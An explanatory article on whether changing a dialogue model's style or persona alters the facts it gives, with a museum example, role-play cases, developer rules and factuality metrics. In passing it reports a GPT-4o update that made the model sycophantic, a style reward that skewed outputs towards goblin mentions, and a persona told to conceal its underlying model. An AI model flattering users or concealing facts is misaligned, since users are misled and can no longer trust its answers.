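# Keeping facts intact when a dialogue model's style or persona is changed

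## What does it mean to change a model's tone and keep its facts?

A dialogue model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, is a computer program that answers people in conversation. Its developers can make it give the same information formally, chattily or in Shakespeare's English. *Style* is how something is said, and a *persona* is a lasting character or manner given to a model, such as a warm companion or a named fictional figure. *Steering* is any deliberate change to either. Steering acts on the same process that produces the facts in an answer, so a change meant to affect only the tone can also alter the content.

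### Where an answer's facts come from

A dialogue model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. A neural network assigns a probability to each token that could come next, given all the text so far. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again, until the answer is complete. The same process produces both facts, such as the price of a ticket, and tone, such as the exclamation mark after it. Many current models write out some reasoning before they answer, and they produce that reasoning in the same way.

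The information behind these predictions comes from two places. Training on a very large body of text leaves some knowledge of the world in the network's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and a model can answer from that alone. Someone can also supply a *source*, which is a document, database record or search result that the answer should follow. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Stylized Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation via Disentangled Template Rewriting*, describe a simple way to use a source, which is to join the conversation so far and the document into one long input and have a network generate a reply from it. They write their overall goal as P(Y | K, U, S), the probability of a reply Y given a document K, a conversation U and a style S. In this expression, style is a condition on the whole reply, as the document is.

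An answer is *faithful* if it agrees with the source, even if the source is wrong, and *accurate* if it agrees with the world. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests from Meta, illustrates the difference with a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. If a user asks where the document says the Games took place and the model answers Paris, the answer is accurate but unfaithful. Another example has no document, so faithfulness doesn't apply. A model whose training data ends in September 2023 names Tokyo as the latest host, which matches what it learned but was out of date by the end of 2024.

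Researchers often call both kinds of failure "hallucination", but they disagree about what the word covers. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) divides hallucinations into conflicts with world knowledge and conflicts with the supplied input. Bang and colleagues object to the first category. They would reserve the word for output that departs from the input or the training data, and treat truth as a separate matter, because a model can invent less by declining to answer when unsure without gaining any knowledge. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from the overlapping schemes that the field is still settling its categories. To interpret a claim that a restyled model "hallucinates less", readers therefore need to know what the experimenters compared its answers with.

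### A museum and four kinds of error

Suppose a museum puts a dialogue model on its website and supplies a short source. The museum opened in 1904. It closes on Mondays. Admission costs 12 euros and is free for under-18s. Dogs are not allowed. The museum asks for a cheerful tone, and a visitor who wants to know about visiting gets this reply:

> Hello! We've been welcoming visitors since 1904, and we'd love to see you any day except Monday. Tickets are just 10 euros, under-18s come in free, and there's a lovely café for afterwards!

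A second attempt mentions the dogs, but the visitor learns only that "dogs may be happier at home". The two replies contain four different errors when compared with the source.

| In the source | In the restyled reply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Opened in 1904 | "since 1904" | Kept |
| Closed on Mondays | "any day except Monday" | Kept |
| Free for under-18s | "under-18s come in free" | Kept |
| Admission 12 euros | "just 10 euros" | Distortion |
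| No dogs | No mention | Omission |
| No mention of a café | "a lovely café" | Addition |
| No dogs | "dogs may be happier at home" | Softening |

A *distortion* changes a fact, an *omission* leaves one out, and an *addition* introduces one that is not in the source. *Softening* states a fact more weakly than the source warrants. Whether a missing fact counts as an error depends on the task. Leaving out the rule about dogs is an error if a visitor asked for the visiting rules, but not if they asked only about opening hours.

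Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, break an answer into individual claims and compare each with a reference text. In these terms, a distortion contradicts the reference, as the 10-euro price does, while an addition is neither supported nor contradicted by it, like the café. Under a strict faithfulness test, an answer fails if it contains even one claim of either kind. Under their more lenient test of factual correctness, an answer fails only if a claim contradicts the reference or is specific and false. If the museum does have a café, the model guessed correctly without support from the source, so the reply's last clause fails the first test but passes the second.

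A reply can also be faithful to its source but inaccurate. If the museum raised its price to 14 euros last week and nobody updated the source, a reply that gives the old price of 12 euros matches the source but is wrong, and no restyling method could fix that.

Both of Valjakka and colleagues' tests start from the claims in the reply, so neither can fail a reply for never mentioning dogs. Catching an omission requires checking whether each fact in the source appears in the reply. Softening a rule causes a different problem. "Dogs may be happier at home" could be true of every dog in the city, but it no longer states a rule, and a visitor might reasonably read it as advice and bring the dog anyway.

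### Why developers want control over style

Early systems that answered from documents were often tiresome to talk to. Sun and colleagues complained that models built to express knowledge accurately tended to copy large sections of their documents, typically from Wikipedia, and so sounded "pedantic". They wanted replies that were polite or had a positive or negative sentiment, because they thought people would find such conversations more natural and keep coming back to them. Their complaint also shows that the unsteered answers already had a style, that of an encyclopedia.

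Ordinary users can now change a model's style. OpenAI offers ChatGPT's default manner and six alternatives: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. In December 2025, the company added separate controls for traits such as warmth and enthusiasm, as Engadget reported in *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. On its help page for these controls, *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promises the same capabilities with a different "vibe" and specifies that a less warm reply should keep the same length and completeness. Anthropic has a similar standard for editing. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) reason that a user who asks for better flow in an essay probably does not want substantive changes to its content.

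The companies' stated ideal is to change tone without changing content, but OpenAI's own examples do not quite meet it. OpenAI prints sample answers to the question "Do ants farm fungi?" in each of the seven styles. The default answer names the fungus and explains that the ants weed out competitors and protect the crop from pests. The Efficient answer omits all of this. The Quirky answer adds that ants were already running "mushroom ranches" while dinosaurs were still about. Schultz, Sosa-Calvo and colleagues, in *The coevolution of fungus-ant agriculture*, estimate that ant farming began roughly 66 million years ago. On that estimate the added claim is doubtful at best, because ant farming began around the time of the asteroid impact that wiped out all dinosaurs except birds.

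There was no source, so the question is whether the answers are accurate, and the default answer is only a point of comparison. The samples are weak evidence, because two answers to one question can differ even when the style is the same, and OpenAI chose these to show off tone. But they are what a reader would expect if "efficient" meant fewer facts and "quirky" meant more colourful ones.

### Four ways to steer

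**Prompting** specifies the desired style in the text the model receives. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) quotes part of one such instruction, written for a ChatGPT personality that OpenAI has since withdrawn. The instruction begins by describing the model as "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". A developer can change the style by editing a sentence, without changing the network.

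**Fine-tuning** trains an existing model further on chosen examples, such as several thousand cheerful replies. This changes the model's parameters, so the new tone persists without an instruction in the prompt.

**Reinforcement learning** also changes the model's parameters, but it uses ratings. The model writes replies, a person or another program rates them, and training makes replies like the highly rated ones more likely. The ratings can reward style, agreement with the source, or both.

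**Activation steering** changes a model's activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes as it processes text, while the model is writing. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, collect pairs of texts that differ mainly in one property, such as positive versus negative sentiment. They record each text's activations at one layer of the network, subtract the negative from the positive, and average the differences over all pairs to get a vector s. Adding λs to the activations at that layer pushes the output towards the property, and the number λ controls how strongly.

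Experiments on how well these methods control style often don't measure what the methods do to facts. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that prompting steered personality, sentiment and language features better overall than activation steering did, although activation steering could match or beat it on the broadest instructions. Braun and colleagues found activation steering stronger than prompting in small models and about equal in large ones. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering across 50 behaviours, and scored the replies for coherence, relevance and how well they showed the trait. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026), 190 people rated emotionally steered text, which remained comprehensible at moderate steering strengths. The museum's cheerful reply would do well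 on all these measures even with the wrong price in it.

### Why the facts may change

One reason is that a system that changes style has to separate the style words from the content words, and it can make mistakes. Sun and colleagues describe a model that learned to fill in blanks from a collection of stylised text. It correctly restores a missing "good", but it fills in "beef" where the missing word is "pizza". In another of their examples, a system must turn a negative reply into a positive one. It should remove words such as "horrible", which express the speaker's attitude, but keep a "bad" that comes from the document, because that word is part of what the document reports. Their remedy, disentangled template rewriting, marks the style words in a draft and replaces only those.

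Steering the style too strongly makes such failures worse. When Braun and colleagues raised the steering strength in news summaries and other texts, the models began to fabricate facts that suited the intended tone, and at still higher strengths they repeated themselves. These problems were much more common when steering sentiment than readability, and larger models were less affected than smaller ones.

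The other reason is that a style can bring habits with it. Models learn from text in which ways of speaking and behaving occur together, so a request for one may bring the other. Developers sometimes want this. In the April 2025 version of its published rules for model behaviour, OpenAI (2025) states that a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the default against swearing.

OpenAI, by contrast, found a change that nobody had asked for. Its models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins more and more often, and it traced much of this to the Nerdy personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. The cause was a reward meant to encourage a playful, nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets that the company audited, this reward tended to score an answer that mentioned one of these creatures higher than an answer to the same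 problem that didn't. As training went on, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers written without the Nerdy instruction as in answers written with it. Askell and colleagues report a similar experience at Anthropic, where training a model to show even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects.

A habit of mentioning goblins doesn't make a model's answers less accurate, but other habits can. *SpecEval* (2025) notes that an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model excessively *sycophantic*, meaning that it agreed with users even when they were wrong. A model with that habit might tell a visitor who assumes the museum allows dogs that it does. A model that habitually reassures people would tend to give the softened version of the ban, which is one of the worries about training models to sound warm, and one that habitually keeps its answers short would leave the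 ban out.

The two causes probably call for different remedies. Slips in rewriting should become rarer as models get better at following a source. There is less reason to expect that of habits, because a model that plays a persona more convincingly may also reproduce more of the persona's failings. Habits can also cause errors when the model is answering from its own knowledge, with no text to rewrite. A single reply is seldom enough to tell which cause was at work. The 10-euro ticket could be a botched substitution, or the cheerful host persona could have led the model to give a more appealing price.

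## Which parts of an answer are style and which are fact?

A request for the same facts in a different tone assumes that facts and tone can be separated. *Text style transfer*, the task of rewriting an existing text in a new style, relies on the same assumption. *Deep Learning for Text Style Transfer* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2020) surveys more than 100 papers on the task and defines it as p(x′ | a, x), the probability of a new sentence x′ given a style a and an original sentence x. In its example, x is "Come and sit!", the style is formal, and x′ is "Please consider taking a seat." Including x is meant to preserve the content when the style changes.

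The assumption works for this pair, since both sentences invite someone to sit down. But many ordinary words carry both style and content. "Overpriced", for example, expresses annoyance and also tells the reader something about the price. According to *Text Style Transfer* (2024), an introductory overview, some tasks make the stronger assumption that each token carries only one or the other. If that were true, a system could find the style tokens, replace them and leave the rest alone.

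### Is a good review a restyled bad one?

In the work that Jin and colleagues survey, the most popular task is turning negative reviews into positive ones, or the reverse. The training data usually come from Yelp, a website where customers review businesses. Researchers separate reviews with low star ratings from those with high ratings, and a model learns to rewrite sentences from one group to resemble the other.

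Whether changing a review's sentiment counts as changing its style depends on the definition. Linguists treat style as the manner in which a meaning is expressed, and the meaning itself as content. Most builders of neural networks use a data-driven definition, in which content is whatever two collections of text share and style is whatever differs between them. Sentiment counts as style under that definition because the researchers sorted the reviews by sentiment.

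One argument for the data-driven definition is practical. Training a neural network takes many examples, and few linguistic styles come with large collections of text. Jin and colleagues give cheerfulness as an example of a style that lacks one, while star ratings are plentiful. Another argument is that speakers can change their attitude to a fact without changing the fact. For example, "Sadly, the train takes four hours" and "Happily, the train takes four hours" give the same journey time.

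Most complaints don't divide so neatly into style and fact. Suppose a reviewer writes, "The soup was cold and we waited an hour for it." To make the review positive, a system has to write that the soup was hot or the service quick, which describes a different meal. Jin and colleagues themselves call the opinion in Yelp reviews "more of a content-related attribute". They list sentiment under "content preferences", with topic and political affiliation, and keep it apart from formality and politeness. A literature review from the same period, also called *Text Style Transfer* (2020), makes the critics' point that changing the sentiment of a sentence arguably changes its meaning.

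The data-driven definition can even count the type of restaurant in a review as style, though few people choosing where to eat would agree. Jin and colleagues describe a version of the task in which a system might have to turn a man's positive review of an Asian restaurant into a woman's negative review of an American one.

*Contextualizing Variation in Text Style Transfer Datasets* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of entanglement between style and what a text says. In *meaning entanglement*, a change of style can keep the details but alter what the sentence means, as when a review changes from negative to positive. In *content entanglement*, a change of style adds or removes details. For example, rewriting an expert's text for lay readers can keep its meaning but lose detail, because professional sentences are hard to carry over in full. The distinction helps in deciding what to check, such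 as distortions in a cheerful rewrite or omissions in a simplified one.

For anyone who cares about facts, the critics have the stronger argument, and it affects how to read the field's results. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (2025) includes a prompt for rating content preservation from 1 to 5. The rater should consider only the information conveyed, but ignore any differences due to the change of sentiment. Under that instruction, a rater could count a change from cold soup to hot soup as lost information or as a successful change of sentiment, so a high score in such an experiment is poor evidence that the facts survived. *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021) complains more generally that researchers pursue acceptable scores and neglect the peculiarities of each style.

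The critics' case is even stronger for a dialogue model. A human reviewer who calls a restaurant wonderful is reporting an experience, but a model has never eaten there, so a reader can only take its enthusiasm as a claim about the restaurant. When the model has a source, Sun and colleagues' rule of keeping the word "bad" when it comes from the document is sensible, and it works as long as the source contains a neutral fact that the attitude can be about.

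### Hedges and warnings

Words such as "may", "probably" and "I think" can be part of an answer's factual content, although they look even more like style than sentiment does. To show how language reflects the speaker and the situation, Jin and colleagues open their survey by observing that an uncertain speaker is more likely to say "This is true, isn't it?" than "This is definitely true." A listener who needs to know whether the claim is true learns something different from each sentence.

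The difference matters most when someone will act on the answer. Compare two versions of a medical sentence:

> The rash may be an allergic reaction to the antibiotic.
>
> The rash is an allergic reaction to the antibiotic.

The hedged version presents an allergy as one possible cause of the rash, which is a fair statement of the evidence even if tests later show that a virus caused it. Without the hedge, the sentence presents an allergy as the definite cause and would be false in that case. The hedge gives a patient a reason to get the rash checked, whereas a patient who reads the version without it might stop the treatment and tell every future doctor about an unconfirmed allergy. Removing that one word makes the sentence shorter and more direct, which fits a request for a confident tone, but it also makes the claim stronger than it is in the source. This is the opposite distortion from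 softening.

Some hedges can be deleted without harm, though. In "You may want to bring a coat", the "may" is politeness, and "Bring a coat" gives the same advice. A system therefore can't use a list of hedging words to decide which ones to keep. The same polite phrase can also be harmless in one sentence and dangerous in another. "Please consider" is fine in "Please consider taking a seat", but "Please consider calling an ambulance" makes an emergency sound optional.

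If a model is restyling a leaflet that says "may", a faithful version keeps that doubt, however sure the model would be without the leaflet. But if the model is answering from its own knowledge, a hedge should reflect how likely the answer is to be wrong. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's rules for its models, deals mostly with the second case. It ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

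Under this ranking, a needless hedge is also a fault. One of OpenAI's examples concerns MD5 hashes, which are strings of characters that a program computes from a piece of text. The hash of "hello" appears all over the web, so the model should simply give it, and adding "If I remember correctly" is a minor flaw. The model has not memorised the hash of "gremlin", so it should say that it isn't sure and recommend a tool. Rounding a number can also be a way of hedging. For the number of large animal species that died out in the last ice age, "over 100" and "100-150" are both acceptable, but "127" is a violation because it implies a precision the model doesn't have.

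Warnings raise a similar problem. "Do not take this medicine with alcohol" conveys a risk, while a friendlier "best enjoyed without a glass of wine" sounds like advice about flavour. Repeating a warning for the fourth time, however, adds no information. Developers have to decide which warnings are informative, often while working on tone. In its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI promises that a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant will bring fewer "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing". The company presents the update as work on tone, relevance and conversational flow, and also promises more accurate answers. If any of the removed caveats were necessary, the answers lost information, and a user who sees only the smoother answer cannot check whether this happened.

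### What should a character know?

In role-play, a factually correct answer can be a mistake. A medieval monk should not know about aeroplanes, so if a user asks him for the fastest way from Paris to Rome, a reply describing weeks of travel by horse is right for the character. The same reply would be useless to a user planning a real trip.

Researchers who study role-play usually judge an answer by what the character would know. *Character-LLM* (2023) trained models to portray figures such as Beethoven and tested them with a question about writing Python code. Alpaca, a general-purpose model of the time, answered as though programming were within Beethoven's expertise. Models trained only on Beethoven's experiences also answered. The researchers then added fewer than 100 "protective scenes" per character to the training data, which taught the model to stay within the character's knowledge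 and refuse the Python question.

The researchers use "hallucination" to mean expertise the character shouldn't have. Working Python code would count if the character shouldn't be able to write it, because they judge answers against the character rather than against the world or a source. An experimenter could therefore reduce this kind of hallucination by making a model withhold true statements.

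*TimeChara* (2024) tests the same ability more finely, by placing characters at a particular moment in their story. A character from the first book of a series should know what has happened so far but not how the last book ends. A reply counts as a hallucination if it shows knowledge that contradicts the character's identity or timeline. An automated process generated 10,895 test items, which exposed significant problems in the leading models of the time, including GPT-4o. The paper also introduces a method that breaks the reasoning into steps and consults "narrative experts", which reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

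*TimeChara* argues for such characters on the grounds of immersion, avoiding spoilers and fans' enjoyment. These are good reasons for a game, but a high score on a test like this shows that a model can leave out what it knows, which is the wrong skill for a service that informs people. A request for a persona often doesn't make clear which skill is needed. Someone who asks for jet engines "explained by a medieval monk" almost certainly wants the monk's voice and a modern engineer's knowledge. If the museum gave its assistant a monk persona, visitors would still need the ticket price. *Character-LLM* acknowledges the appeal of such mixtures and suggests that great minds of the past could draw on knowledge no human could memorise.

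### What the developers' rules permit

Developers must decide in advance when a character may say something false. OpenAI lets its models say false things where "a reasonable user would not expect veracity", and gives creative writing and role-play as examples. If a user asks for invented government statistics for a satirical article, the model may supply an unemployment rate of 2.3%, because the user knows it is made up. By this standard, a model playing the monk may be ignorant of aeroplanes when the user is playing a game, but not when the user sincerely wants to know how to reach Rome.

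The same document makes no such exception for kindness and forbids even "white lies" told to make someone feel better. In its example, a user who has cheated on a girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive it. The model may be sympathetic, but it should not say it is sure she will. The document also calls for an optimistic manner that "doesn't sugar-coat things or overly soften its responses".

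A rule's level of authority determines how easily a change of persona can override it. A user or developer can override a "user" rule only with an explicit instruction, but can override a "guideline" with an implied one, such as a request for a realistic pirate.

| Rule in the October 2025 *Model Spec* | Level | Can a persona override it by implication? |
|---|---|---|
| Do not lie | User | No |
| Do not flatter or simply agree | User | No |
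| Avoid factual errors | User | No |
| Express uncertainty | Guideline | Yes |
| Be warm | Guideline | Yes |

The fourth row is awkward because expressing uncertainty sits at the same level as warmth, so a bold personality might reasonably imply fewer hedges. It cannot license a false statement, because OpenAI promises that customisation in ChatGPT will never override anything above the guideline level. The rule against lying partly resolves the problem with hedges, since it includes an instruction to clarify uncertainty "whenever needed", but it does not specify how a model should weigh that instruction against a persona that is supposed to sound confident.

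Explicit instructions can also change what a model says about itself. In another of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the model to play a bot called Fred and conceal that it runs on GPT-4. When a user asks about this, the approved reply is that Fred isn't sure. OpenAI adds that a developer who uses its models to mislead people may be breaking its usage policies, but that the model should still comply.

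For rewriting a supplied text, the rule is close to faithfulness as defined earlier. The model should change only what the user or developer asked it to change. For example, a model that has to add type labels to code with a bug in it, and output only the code, should leave the bug in place. In a conversation, it should still leave the bug but may point it out. With the same approach, a model restyling a leaflet could keep an out-of-date price and add a separate note that the price may have changed.

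These are statements of intent, and OpenAI says that its released models "do not yet fully reflect" them. The company has revised the document since October 2025. It says the December 2025 revision mainly added principles for teenage users, and the August 2026 revision clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

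Anthropic uses its constitution directly in training, and Askell and colleagues write that the document's content "directly shapes Claude's behavior". Anthropic calls things said while playing devil's advocate or another character "performative assertions". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, includes them among the few situations in which an honest speaker may say something false. OpenAI makes much the same exemption for role-play.

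### A test, and where it is hard to apply

These cases suggest a workable test, which is that a change is stylistic if a reader would draw the same conclusions about the world from both versions. The formal invitation to sit down passes. The soup that turns from cold to hot fails, and so does the diagnosis that loses its "may". OpenAI's rule of thumb for hedges is similar: a model should mention uncertainty whenever doing so "would (or should) influence the user's behavior". The test needs the same "should", because some people ignore every warning, and their indifference would make warnings a matter of style unless the test assumes a reasonably attentive reader.

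Even attentive readers differ in what they know. If a model rewrites "stage 2 hypertension" as "high blood pressure", a doctor loses information about how severe the condition is, but a patient who doesn't know the original term learns more from the new one. Whether the rewrite passes the test depends on the reader, so anyone applying the test has to decide first who that reader is and what they need to find out.

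Emphasis and tone can also change what a reader takes from an answer, even when the facts stay the same. "Ninety in a hundred patients survive the operation" and "ten in a hundred patients die" report the same statistic, yet a frightened patient might well agree to the operation after reading one and refuse it after reading the other. If a model delivers a worrying test result in a breezy voice, the reader may think it can't be serious, although every sentence agrees with the laboratory's report. A strict version of the test would fail the breezy answer, but a checker that compared the two texts claim by claim would pass it.

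Whether a role-played answer misleads readers depends on whether they know it is role-play. If a model playing a medieval monk says that the quickest way to Rome is by horse, the user who set up the game learns only that medieval journeys were slow, but a child who joins halfway through could think the claim is true today.

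## How can one tell whether the facts survived?

Anyone who knows the museum's prices can read its cheerful reply and see that the price is wrong. Researchers who compare thousands of restyled answers need a measure that a computer can apply, and many of the measures they use come from grading translations and summaries. Restyled answers are hard to grade with these measures because a good one may share few words with the original while agreeing with it on every fact.

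### Counting claims

The most direct method is to count how many of an answer's claims the source supports. The museum's cheerful reply makes five claims, and the source supports three of them, but not the 10-euro price or the café. *Precision*, the share of the answer's claims that the source supports, is therefore 3/5.

*Recall* is the share of the source's facts that the reply states correctly. The source contains five facts, but the reply gets the price wrong and omits the ban on dogs, so recall is also 3/5. The two scores match only by coincidence, because the invented café lowers precision, the missing ban lowers recall, and the wrong price lowers both.

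A reply can score perfectly on one measure and badly on the other. "We opened in 1904" has a precision of 1 but a recall of 1/5. A reply that gives all five facts but invents ten attractions has a recall of 1 and a precision of 5/15. Researchers often combine precision P and recall R into F1, their harmonic mean, which is 2PR/(P + R) and is low if either one is low.

| Reply | Precision | Recall | F1 |
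|---|---|---|---|
| The cheerful reply | 3/5 | 3/5 | 0.60 |
| Opening year only | 1 | 1/5 | 0.33 |
| All five facts and ten invented attractions | 1/3 | 1 | 0.50 |
| All five facts, with the dog ban softened | 4/5 or 1 | 4/5 or 1 | 0.80 or 1.00 |

The result in the last row depends on whether the checker accepts "dogs may be happier at home" as a version of the ban. The scores also weight the opening year and the price equally, though most visitors would care more about the price.

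When a model answers from its own knowledge, there is no reference list of facts to measure recall against. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) uses a common substitute, which divides the number of supported claims by a fixed target K and caps the result at 1. Recall then depends only on how many claims are supported. Suppose a web search confirms that the museum has a café. The cheerful reply then has four supported claims, and the one about the café makes up for the missing one about dogs. Its recall is 4/5 if K = 5 and 1/5 if K = 20.

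Amatya and colleagues compared five ways of training models to be more factual. They found that the choice of K, the evidence and the judging model each affected the results more than any of the training methods did. Removing claims that were true but irrelevant to the question also lowered precision by 4 to 15 points for the methods that gave long answers.

### Shared words

Counting words is faster and much easier than counting claims by hand. Token F1 applies the formula above to the words that an answer shares with a reference text. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, counts how many of the answer's short runs of words appear in the reference. ROUGE, which comes from summarisation, mainly counts how many of the reference's runs appear in the answer.

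If the reference answer is "Admission costs 12 euros", then "Admission costs 10 euros" shares three of its four words and gets a token F1 of 0.75. "Tickets are 12 euros" is correct but shares only two words, so it gets 0.5. The wrong answer scores higher because it keeps more of the reference's wording, and an answer in a new style will usually keep less.

*TRUE* (2022), which compares measures of factual consistency, notes that all three word-overlap measures correlate only weakly with factual consistency. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which ROUGE sometimes gave higher scores to summaries with more planted errors.

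### Similar meanings

Embedding measures can compare texts that use different words. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a neural network computes for a piece of text, and texts about similar things tend to get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two such lists, and a score of 1 means the directions are the same. BERTScore uses cosine similarity to match each token in one sentence with the most similar token in the other, so "tickets" can match "admission", and then averages the similarities.

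Unfortunately, BERTScore can also match "10" with "12". *FinNuE* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested it on pairs of financial sentences that differed only in their numbers. A sentence reporting a 2% increase in revenue and one reporting a 20% increase scored 0.97 for similarity. Changing 4% to 40% gave a higher score (0.976) than changing 3.56% to 4% (0.964).

BERTScore was somewhat sensitive to how much a number had changed. When Huang and colleagues made random changes to a number in one sentence, it rated the smallest change as closer to the original than the largest in 92% of cases. But when they applied systematic edits, such as shifting a decimal, and compared changes across different sentences, it put only 48% of pairs in the right order, no better than chance. A fixed cut-off score therefore can't reliably separate small changes from large ones.

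A rewrite that reverses an instruction can still get a high similarity score. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a safety check that flagged rewrites whose cosine similarity to the original instruction fell below 0.60. When "withhold the study drug" became "administer the study drug", the score was 0.96. The check missed all 56 harmful edits in the audit. It did worst on changed quantities (distortion) and on "must" weakened to "should" (softening).

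This happens because people can often reverse a sentence's meaning by changing one word, while a faithful paraphrase may replace nearly all of them. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that shared as many words with the original, the two best embedding models told them apart fairly well. Embeddings evidently contain some of the relevant information, but similarity scores in ordinary use mostly reflect wording. The test sets were small, with ten sentence pairs per condition in the main experiment.

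### Inference and questions

An *entailment* checker is a classifier that takes two texts and predicts whether the first makes the second true, contradicts it or leaves it open. Given the museum's source and the claim "Tickets are 10 euros", it should classify the pair as a contradiction. SummaC, a 2022 method, compares every sentence of a summary with every sentence of the source, keeps the best match for each summary sentence and averages the results. Catching the missing ban on dogs would require running the check in reverse, to test whether the answer supports each sentence of the source.

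Question-answering checkers generate questions from either the source or the reply, answer them using each text, and compare the answers. For example, the answer to "How much is admission?" might be 12 euros in the source and 10 in the reply. These checkers can detect an omission if the questions come from the source, but they don't check facts that no question covers.

Both approaches clearly beat word overlap and BERTScore in *TRUE*, but harmless changes of wording can still affect such measures. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) edited summaries without changing their meaning, and the scores from all six measures it tested changed. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) raised the scores of most measures by adding sentences with no content. A cheerful answer is full of such sentences, so its style alone could raise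 its factuality score.

### A test made for restyling

Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025), in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, tested which measures can distinguish a change of style from a change of content. They paired each original sentence with two rewrites. One changed the style a lot and kept the content, while the other changed the style less but contained a deliberate error. For a headline about the presidents of China and Brazil having lunch, the faulty rewrite replaced the Brazilian president with the first lady.

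Three people rated how well each of the 500 rewrites preserved the content. The table shows how closely each measure's scores correlated with human ratings, both on this test and on ordinary output from restyling systems. A correlation of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Measure | Ordinary output | Test with planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.62 | 0.01 |
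| BERTScore | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| QuestEval (question answering) | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3 70B as a judge | 0.64 | 0.82 |

On ordinary output, the similarity measures look about as good as the language model. Pauli and colleagues suspect that successful rewrites in those datasets happen to stay close to the original, so a measure of closeness gives the right result without checking whether the content was preserved. Their own test deliberately removes that correlation, so it shows how the measures can fail but not how often they do in practice. Llama had an advantage because its prompt named the requested style, so it could allow for the changes that style required.

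Not every language model does this well. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* found that GPT-4's judgments matched people's more closely than the traditional measures did, but a Llama model tended to do worse.

### How far do checkers agree with people?

Developers now use language models to check facts in two main ways. A *claim checker* tests an answer one claim or sentence at a time, often after a model has split the answer up. A *language-model judge* evaluates the whole answer at once and gives a verdict or a score.

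*Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) compared five claim checkers with human labels on a collection of 11 datasets. The best, a small specialised model named Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, had an average balanced accuracy of 77.4%, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4 Turbo, a 2024 model, was close behind at 76.2%, but the two often disagreed about which claims were wrong. On five of the collection's 14 parts, fewer than half of the claims flagged by at least one of these two checkers were flagged by both.

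Mistakes in checking single claims also accumulate when judging whole answers, because one unsupported claim makes the whole answer unfaithful. On one set of summaries, GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the share of unsupported claims by up to 12.9 percentage points, and the share of summaries with at least one unsupported claim by up to 29.8 percentage points.

Gharsallah and colleagues tested whether scores fall steadily as an answer gets worse. They took correct answers to 100 questions and had a language model corrupt them in four steps. In an answer about American independence, the first step moved the Declaration from July 4 to August 5, and by the last step the colonies were escaping Spanish rule. The scores from claim checkers correlated with the damage at −0.82 to −0.87, where −1 would be perfect. For judges, the correlation was −0.62 to −0.74. Llama 3.3 70B was in both groups. Its correlation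 was −0.83 when it split answers into claims for an entailment model and −0.74 when it judged them whole, so the method seems to matter, not just the model. The experiments date from 2025 and used small or older models.

This result doesn't contradict the Llama judge's strong performance in the restyling test. Pauli and colleagues didn't include a claim checker of this kind. Gharsallah and colleagues didn't restyle anything, though they name changes that preserve the facts as the next thing to test. So neither study settles which method is better for restyled answers.

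Some of the disagreement between checkers and people is due to human error. *TRUE* re-examined 80 examples where its three best measures all disagreed with the human label, and found that the label was wrong in 35. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) also found ambiguous and mislabelled examples in fact-checking benchmarks, so the accuracy figures may understate how good the checkers are.

Human ratings can also miss factual errors if raters are asked to judge something other than accuracy. Sun and colleagues took 500 test examples and asked three annotators which of two replies was more relevant to the document. The annotators agreed well with one another, but a reply can be just as relevant when it gets a fact wrong, such as giving the museum's price as 10 euros when its leaflet lists 12.

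### Does style sway them?

Wording seems to affect claim checkers' verdicts. Godbole and Jia found that the checkers tended to reject true claims that paraphrased the source heavily. In summaries and long answers, the checkers caught only about half of the false claims that copied most of the source's wording. A checker could therefore reject an accurate answer written in Shakespeare's English but accept a lightly restyled one with a single wrong digit. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) reports similar errors in a small checker, which sometimes accepted a claim because it shared words with the source and sometimes misread a negation.

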